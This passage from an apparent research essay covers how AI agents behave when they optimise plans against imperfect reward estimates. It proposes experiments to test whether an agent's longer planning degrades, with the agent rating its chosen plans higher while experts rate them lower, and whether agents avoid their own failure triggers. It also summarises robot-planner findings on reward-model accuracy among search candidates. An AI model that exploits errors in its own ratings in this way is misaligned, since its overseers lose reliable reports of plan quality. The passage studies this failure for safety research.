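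An agent that settles for a good-enough plan still needs these conditions. Taking the first plan that comes to mind and is acceptable by its values amounts to choosing at random among all acceptable plans, so the threshold theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies. If errors are independent of true reward and have much heavier tails, a strict enough standard gives no benefit. A looser standard can still work well, but on hard tasks, often very few ordinary plans are good enough.

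### A test that would separate the two sides

Turner and his critics make different predictions about what happens when an agent thinks for longer. To test these predictions, a researcher could have an agent write and rate many plans for each task, then have an outside program pick the highest-rated one. The agent would also plan the same tasks by itself, with enough time to consider about as many options. Experts would judge the plans without knowing which method produced them.

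Turner and his critics should both expect outside selection to eventually give worse results if the ratings have exploitable errors. If Turner is right, the agent's own planning should keep improving or level off as it gets more time. If his critics are right, its planning should also get worse, and the agent should rate its chosen plans higher as the experts rate them lower. Detecting a drop in success from 60% to 50% would take roughly 390 tasks at each level of effort.

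Another experiment could test whether agents avoid their own triggers, the situations in which they reliably choose badly. The researcher would first find an agent's triggers, then set tasks in which it can either enter or avoid those situations. Comparing how often the agent enters them with how often an earlier version did would give the density ratio for those situations.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run either test on a language model agent. The closest is Bakshi and Bose's work on robot planners, but their planner searches from outside for plans that a learned reward model favors, so it covers only the half of the comparison on which both sides agree. Their results show that the reward model's ratings need to be checked on the plans the search considers. For the hopping robot, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.08 with true reward on the labeled data but 0.66 among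 the planner's candidates. The drawer model looked accurate on held-out data but was nearly useless among the candidates. Unfamiliar situations alone were not a reliable warning. On the window-opening task, most of the states the robot reached were unlike the training data even without search, and search still helped.
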